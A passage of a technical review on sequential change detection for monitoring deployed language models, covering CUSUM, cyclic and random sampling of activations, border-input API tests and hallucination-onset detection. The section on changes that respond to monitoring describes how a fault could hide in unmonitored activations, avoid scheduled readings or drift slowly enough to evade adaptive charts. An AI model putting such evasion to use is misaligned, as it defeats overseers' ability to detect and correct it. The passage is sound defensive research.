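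For longer periods, the best threshold varies with the recent readings. A strong latest reading will still count at the next step, so the operator has more to gain by waiting. Tajer and Heydari prove that this rule is exactly optimal for an average measure of success. An earlier version of their work also claimed exact optimality in the worst case, but they now prove only an upper bound for that case. A fixed threshold is enough, to first order, when d grows faster than (log γ)/I, which equals 28 readings for a shift of one standard deviation.

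No stopping rule can make up for failing to read the affected stream. *Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication* (Chandar and Tchamkerten, 2015) proves a version of this for a single stream that the observer reads only some of the time. If the observer takes, on average, far less than one reading in a period as long as the change, the probability of missing the change completely tends to one. Choosing the reading times adaptively doesn't help, because every reading before the change follows the baseline and gives no clue about when the change will come.

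With many streams, the operator can read at most qd different ones in d requests. If the affected stream is equally likely to be any of the K streams, the chance of reading it at least once during the change is at most qd/K under any sampling rule. The table compares this limit with the approximate performance of the cyclic rule for a shift of one standard deviation.

| Duration of the change | Chance of an alarm in time, cyclic rule with ten streams | Upper limit for any rule with ten streams |
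|---|---|---|
| 100 requests (9 seconds) | 2% | 10% |
| 500 requests (43 seconds) | 13% | 50% |
| 1,000 requests (1.4 minutes) | 27% | 100% |
| 5,000 requests (7 minutes) | 85% | 100% |
| 10,000 requests (14 minutes) | 98% | 100% |

An operator who read all 10,000 streams would detect even the shortest of these changes more than 99% of the time. Smaller shifts have to last much longer to be detected. With ten streams, the cyclic rule would detect an hour-long shift of 0.1 only about one time in six.

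Based on the table, the operator would have to cut the list to about 1,700 streams or raise the budget to about 60 to detect 90% of changes that last 1,000 requests. Recurring faults are easier to catch because each recurrence gives the operator another chance. If a fault lasted 1,000 requests and came back ten times in the same stream, the operator would have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

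### Changes in how streams vary together

A fault can change the relationship between two streams without changing either one alone. Suppose two activations are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault gives them a correlation of 0.7 without changing their means or standard deviations. Any reading of one activation alone is equally probable before and after the fault, so its likelihood ratio is always 1 and its information is zero. Detectors that each read a single stream would therefore never accumulate evidence of the fault, regardless of how many there were or how long they ran.

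The operator has to read both activations on the same request. For a correlation of ρ, the information in each pair of readings is −½ log(1 − ρ²). This is 0.34 when ρ = 0.7, so detecting the fault in a known pair takes about 41 requests. When ρ = 0.1, it takes about 2,750.

*Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer, 2024) adapts the cyclic rule to this problem. The operator follows one pair of streams at a time instead of one stream, with the same threshold of log γ. If every affected pair takes on the same known correlation, the rule is first-order optimal among rules that read two streams at a time.

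As with single streams, the first-order result omits the search time, which is now far longer. 10,000 streams form about 50 million pairs, from K(K − 1)/2. Each request reads ten streams and so covers 45 pairs, which means that covering every pair once takes at least 1.1 million requests. If the fault affects just one pair, the operator needs more than half a day on average to read its two streams together for the first time, compared with 500 requests for a single affected stream.

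The search is much shorter if the fault links many streams. When 100 streams all become correlated, they form 4,950 affected pairs, about one in every 10,000 pairs, so a random set of ten streams includes an affected pair about once in 220 requests. The search is also shorter if the operator knows that at least one pair of neighboring streams must be affected. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the operator then needs to test only the K − 1 neighboring pairs.

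Reading more streams at a time can slow detection. In simulations with ten streams, a correlation of 0.7 and an average run length of 100, detection was slower when reading three streams at a time than when reading two. Ten streams form 120 possible triplets but only 45 pairs, and a triplet can change in several ways. At a correlation of 0.95, detection was faster with three streams in most cases.

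An operator who can read a whole layer at once avoids the search. Running a CUSUM on all 50 million pairs raises the threshold from 13.8 to 31.5, so a correlation of 0.7 takes about 94 requests to detect. Storing the running totals would take about 200 megabytes.

### Changes that respond to monitoring

The choice of what to monitor can also affect where a fault appears. If engineers adjust a model until ten monitored metrics return to normal, any remaining fault is one those metrics don't show. Training can have the same effect if it penalizes the model whenever a probe's score rises. The model may lose the unwanted behavior, or may keep it but represent it in activations that the probe doesn't read. The affected streams are then no longer a fixed unknown set, and the fault is most likely to be in the streams the operator monitors least.

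In *Quickest Detection of Moving Anomalies in Sensor Networks*, Rovatsos, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2020) consider an extreme case in which the affected streams can change at every step. They judge a detector by its delay under the sequence of affected streams that is hardest for it to detect. They prove that when all streams have the same distributions and one is affected at a time, the exactly optimal detector averages the K likelihood ratios at each step and runs CUSUM on the average. The equal weights make every sequence equally easy to detect.

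Detecting a moving shift is still slow, because evidence no longer builds up in any one stream. In the running example, if a shift of one standard deviation moved at every request, detecting it would take about 160,000 requests, or nearly four hours, even with all 10,000 streams read, compared with about 46 requests for a fixed shift. With only ten streams read per request, chosen uniformly at random, detecting the moving shift would take about 160 days. Retraining a model takes much longer than one request, so a real fault would probably move far less often.

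When the operator cannot read every stream, choosing streams at random limits how reliably a fault can escape observation. The cyclic rule returns to every stream, but anyone who knows the rule and the readings can predict when. A fault that disappeared whenever its stream was due for a reading would never produce evidence. TSSRP has nearly the same weakness in a long-running service, because its random draws soon stop affecting which streams it chooses.

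Suppose the operator sets aside one of the ten readings on each request for a stream chosen uniformly at random, and runs a separate set of CUSUMs on these readings. Each stream then gets a random reading about once in 10,000 requests. If a fault stays in one stream and avoids only the scheduled readings, about 46 random readings of that stream will reveal it, which takes 11 hours. If the fault stays in one stream and does not react to monitoring, losing one scheduled reading per request lengthens the cyclic rule's search from about 2,600 requests to 2,900. Average-case calculations include this delay but not the benefit of catching faults that avoid scheduled readings, because they assume that the fault is equally likely to be in any stream and stays there.

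Under the same assumption, phasing out random readings looks efficient, as in the windowed procedure of Veeravalli and colleagues. Phasing them out helps the rule reach the first-order limit for a fixed change, but it gradually removes the protection against a reactive change.

A small fault can also go undetected for a long time. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies changes made by an adversary trying to go unnoticed. If the harm per request is proportional to the shift μ, the total harm before detection is about μ × (log γ)/(μ²/2), or 2 log γ/μ. Halving the shift doubles the total harm because detection takes four times as long. Random sampling does not change this trade-off.

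Reading streams at random also doesn't help if the fault avoids all K streams on the list, or if engineers feed the random readings back into training. Training would then optimize against every stream on the list instead of only the scheduled ones, so the operator would need to keep some streams or probes out of training and use them only for monitoring.

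## What has been tested on language models

Most monitoring experiments on language models assume an outside customer who sees only the model's outputs and pays for every query, and who therefore wants as much information as possible per dollar. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts whose answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the model.

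### Prompts with tied answers

They call these prompts border inputs. A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among the high-scoring ones. At temperature zero, it should always choose the highest-scoring token. On a border input, two or more tokens tie for the highest score, so the answer varies between identical queries. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the answer stops varying.

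The case of two leading tokens shows why the tie matters. If their scores differ by d and the temperature is τ, the model chooses the first token with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)). When an update changes the difference by a small amount δ, each query provides information of about

p(1 − p)δ²/(2τ²).

Lowering the temperature increases 1/τ², but the information per query grows only if the two answers are tied, which keeps p at one half. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero much faster than 1/τ² grows, and the information disappears. For δ = 0.01 and an average run length of one million queries, detection with a tie takes about 1.1 million queries at a temperature of 1, but only about 20 near zero. The formula no longer applies near zero because the information levels off at log 2, or 0.69 per query, once the model always gives the same one of the two answers.

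Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many they found to rounding and to small variations between runs. To find border inputs, they sent random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. Nine open models each had between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts. Of 131 commercial endpoints (each is one provider's address for one model), 73% had at least one border input in the first 1,000 prompts. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so the customer has to search again after a major update.

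The controlled tests used copies of the nine open models altered by extra training, by removing weights, or by adding random noise to the weights. With five border inputs queried three times each per check, the method reached an AUC of 0.90. Hourly checks would cost an estimated $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that also used only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Even after a single training step on one example, the AUC for border inputs was 0.87. Querying five border inputs ten times each worked better than querying one of them fifty times.

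### Eight changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days. They queried each border input 50 times to learn its baseline and three times a day after that. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, plus less than half a cent to find the border inputs and learn their baselines.

They counted a change when the distance between the current answers and the baseline stayed below a limit for at least four days, then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five are unconfirmed, and there is no estimate of the average run length, so some could be false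 alarms.

The four-day condition is much slower than the theory requires. If all the ties broke, the 15 queries in one check would provide 15 × 0.69 = 10.4 units of evidence, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 would raise an alarm at the second check. The longer wait protects against temporary variation in the servers, which the calculation ignores.

Border inputs work well because an update to the weights usually changes the scores on almost every prompt, so the customer doesn't have to search for an affected stream, as an operator does when one activation in 10,000 shifts. A fault that affects few requests is much harder to catch this way. Suppose an error like the one at Anthropic in August 2025 sends 0.8% of queries to servers where the tie is broken. The two answers would then move from a 50–50 split to 50.4–49.6. Detecting that change would take about 430,000 queries, or more than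 three years of hourly checks. At the error's peak of 16%, detection would take about 1,100 queries, or three days, but the peak lasted only an hour.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, so one query yields up to 20 numbers instead of one token. In an earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and read the log-probabilities for the reply's first token. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several replies.

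On 290 altered copies of five open models, with ten replies from each version, the method reached an AUC of 0.915 for an estimated $0.14 a year. A test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878 for $332. These results strongly support reading probabilities instead of the outcomes drawn from them where an API allows it, though only 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

They also monitored 189 endpoints every hour, for more than four months in total. Each time, they compared the average log-probabilities of the last 24 replies with those of the 24 before. They reported a change when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They found 37 suspected changes this way, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

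The observation periods total 42.8 years. Even if all 37 alarms were false, one endpoint would average about 14 months between false alarms, so the rule is strict enough. Nobody knows how many changes the rule missed. It compares each day with the day before, so a slow drift would go undetected, and an abrupt change has only about two days to trigger an alarm. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would keep accumulating evidence, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring CUSUM as an alternative.

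### Testing for shifts in behavior

A change in log-probabilities doesn't tell the customer whether the model has become worse. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, monitor a chosen behavior instead. They give each prompt to both the original model and the current one, and a scoring function rates the two answers, for example for toxicity. If the ratings are b and b′, a gambler's wealth is multiplied by

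(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts, and ε is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. The test raises an alarm when the wealth grows from 1 to 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False positives stayed below 5%, but this is a rough check because there were only 24 repetitions per model. In a translation test, the alarm came after about 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs, but the "changed" model was a different model that translated much better.

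These figures understate the delay in a long-running service for two reasons. First, a wealth of 20 requires only log 20 = 3.0 units of evidence, compared with 13.8 for an average run length of one million. Second, the change was present from the first prompt. In a real service, the gambler could lose most of the money before the change. Monitoring by betting avoids this problem by adding new money at every step.

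Human ratings make behavioral monitoring expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a second language model to supplement a small number of human labels. In the paper's experiment, a question-answering model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the baseline method, and its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. Using the second model modestly reduced the delay after step 280, by about an eighth.

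### Agents that are supposed to change

A fixed baseline is a poor fit for agents that learn from their surroundings. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five GPT-4o-mini agents that each had their own memory and exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. At each step, Helm and colleagues summarized the differences among all the agents' answers as a single number and tracked it on a Shewhart chart with limits set at a few standard deviations.

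The chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents kept learning when its limits were based on steps 100 to 300. Most readings stayed within the limits of an adaptive version, which based them on the latest 200 steps. One agent was then made to start giving corrupted answers. The adaptive chart clearly detected the change when it happened quickly but mostly missed it when it happened gradually, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low.

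Helm and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how corrupted answers affect the system, that a slow enough change can always evade a chart whose baseline follows the drift. CUSUM with an adaptive baseline also absorbs slow changes, while with a fixed baseline it accumulates the effects of legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate learning and catch every adversary.

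That conjecture may be too pessimistic for an operator who knows which answers should stay the same. Forty of the 50 questions had fixed answers, so the operator could track accuracy on those against a fixed baseline and use the adaptive chart for the rest. The experiment didn't test this combination. Its evidence on detection rates is also indirect, because the 100 repeated runs for each condition used a simpler program instead of the language model to save money.

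### Measured delay against the lower bound

The closest comparison of theory and measurement concerns changes within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first invented claim in an answer as a change point and each token as one step. The monitor reads 33 features per token, including text statistics and the model's log-probabilities. Itkin estimates that these features provide 3.5 units of information per token, so for an average run length of 100 tokens, the lower bound on detection delay is (log 100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

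Itkin compared several detectors on 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained hallucinations:

| Detector, average run length of 100 tokens | Average delay when it detects the onset | Share of onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

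The fastest detector took about nine times as long as the bound. Itkin traces half of this gap, on a logarithmic scale rather more, to lost information. CUSUM needs the log-likelihood ratio, but the network's score only approximates it. For an imperfect score, the delay is roughly

(log of the average run length)/(ω × m),

where m is the score's average increment after the change and ω is its false-alarm exponent. The product ω × m can never exceed the true information per token. Here it was 0.78 instead of 3.5, which raises the predicted delay from 1.3 tokens to 5.9. Rescaling the score leaves the product unchanged, and extra features hardly helped, because the network did not turn their information into a better score.

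The remaining factor of two is harder to explain. Successive scores were strongly correlated (autocorrelation 0.94), but the usual correction for dependence predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, eleven times the observed delay. That correction is meant for long delays and doesn't apply here, because the alarms came before the scores had time to vary much.

The bound also assumes that the change lasts. By Itkin's figures, hallucinated passages average 11 tokens, and only about a third last 12 or more. Many changes therefore end before the detector can react, which probably contributes to the low detection rates. If each missed onset is counted as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. An average run length of 100 tokens is also very short, since it allows roughly one false alarm per answer of about 120 tokens.

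On this task, most of the improvement over the linear detector came from using a more informative score. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM, a stopping rule that accumulates evidence, saved another 4.5.

### Streams without information, and wrong baselines

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the log-probability of each chosen token minus its expected value as an example of a stream that looks useful but isn't. As long as the model samples from its own distribution, this difference averages zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. When the model gets stuck repeating itself, it is nearly certain of every token, so the difference is close to zero at each step.

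They replaced it with a score that combines repetition and sudden uncertainty, and ran a version of CUSUM on a small model solving 100 mathematics problems. With the baseline set at 0.15, well below the score's usual level, the detector raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of the answers. They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in healthy answers. About 60% of the alarms now fell on failing answers, which made up 38% of all answers. The false-alarm rate was still above the nominal 5%, as expected with autocorrelated scores. The experiment is small, but it confirms that setting the baseline too low can cause many false alarms.

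Other papers use CUSUM to classify prompts and conversations. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the model's uncertainty about each token of a prompt to find adversarial text added at the end. In the paper's main setting, CUSUM's running total has no downward drift before the change. This can work for a short prompt, but in a continuous service the average run length would be only about the square of the threshold, so a threshold of 13.8 would give a false alarm about every 190 independent readings.

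*SafeDream* (2026) runs CUSUM on a risk score for each turn of a conversation, because an attack spread over many turns may leave only weak evidence in each. When the total is high but below the threshold, the system runs a further analysis before deciding. This resembles the two-level scheme of Lubenia and Banerjee.

### Activations and bandit sampling

Alfano and colleagues come closest to a sequential detector on activations. Their Iris probe updates an internal state at every token, so its score can accumulate evidence over a conversation, much like Itkin's recurrent network. In a replay of adaptive attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response was counted as blocked. However, the probe is designed to detect misuse by a user, not drift in the model. It compares each score with a fixed threshold and resets at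 the start of each conversation.

Some evidence suggests that internal readings can speed up detection. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on several streams of an agent's observable behavior, but it acknowledges research in which internal probes predicted an agent's eventual failure from the first round, substantially earlier than observable behavior allowed. That result concerns the failure of a single task, which could happen without any change in the model.

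No published study appears to have run CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts on a deployed model's activations, or on probe scores across requests, to detect drift in the model. None appears to have tested Thompson sampling or another bandit rule for choosing which activations, probes or behavioral metrics to monitor. The evidence for such rules comes from simulations and from data on sensors, images and machines.

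Researchers use bandit methods with language models for purposes other than monitoring. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists work on finding the best prompt under a limited budget and on choosing which model should answer a request. In a fraud detection experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment* (2025) used Thompson sampling to choose among deployed models, and the method was still selecting several of them in later batches. These uses are analogous to monitoring but provide no evidence about it.

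The API experiments don't measure the value of adaptive sampling either. Chauvin and colleagues chose their border inputs before monitoring began and queried all of them at every check, regardless of earlier answers. Their roughly thirtyfold saving came from choosing sensitive prompts in advance. Richter and colleagues leave the choice of informative prompts to future work.

A direct test would be fairly simple with an open model. An experimenter could record all 10,000 activations over a long run of requests, introduce a fault partway through, and then use each sampling rule to choose only ten activations per request. Reading an activation doesn't change it, so the experimenter could compare random sampling, the cyclic rule and Thompson sampling on the same recording. The test should include several kinds of fault, because a fine-tuned model may differ from the original in thousands of activations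 at once, and then even random sampling would find an affected one quickly.
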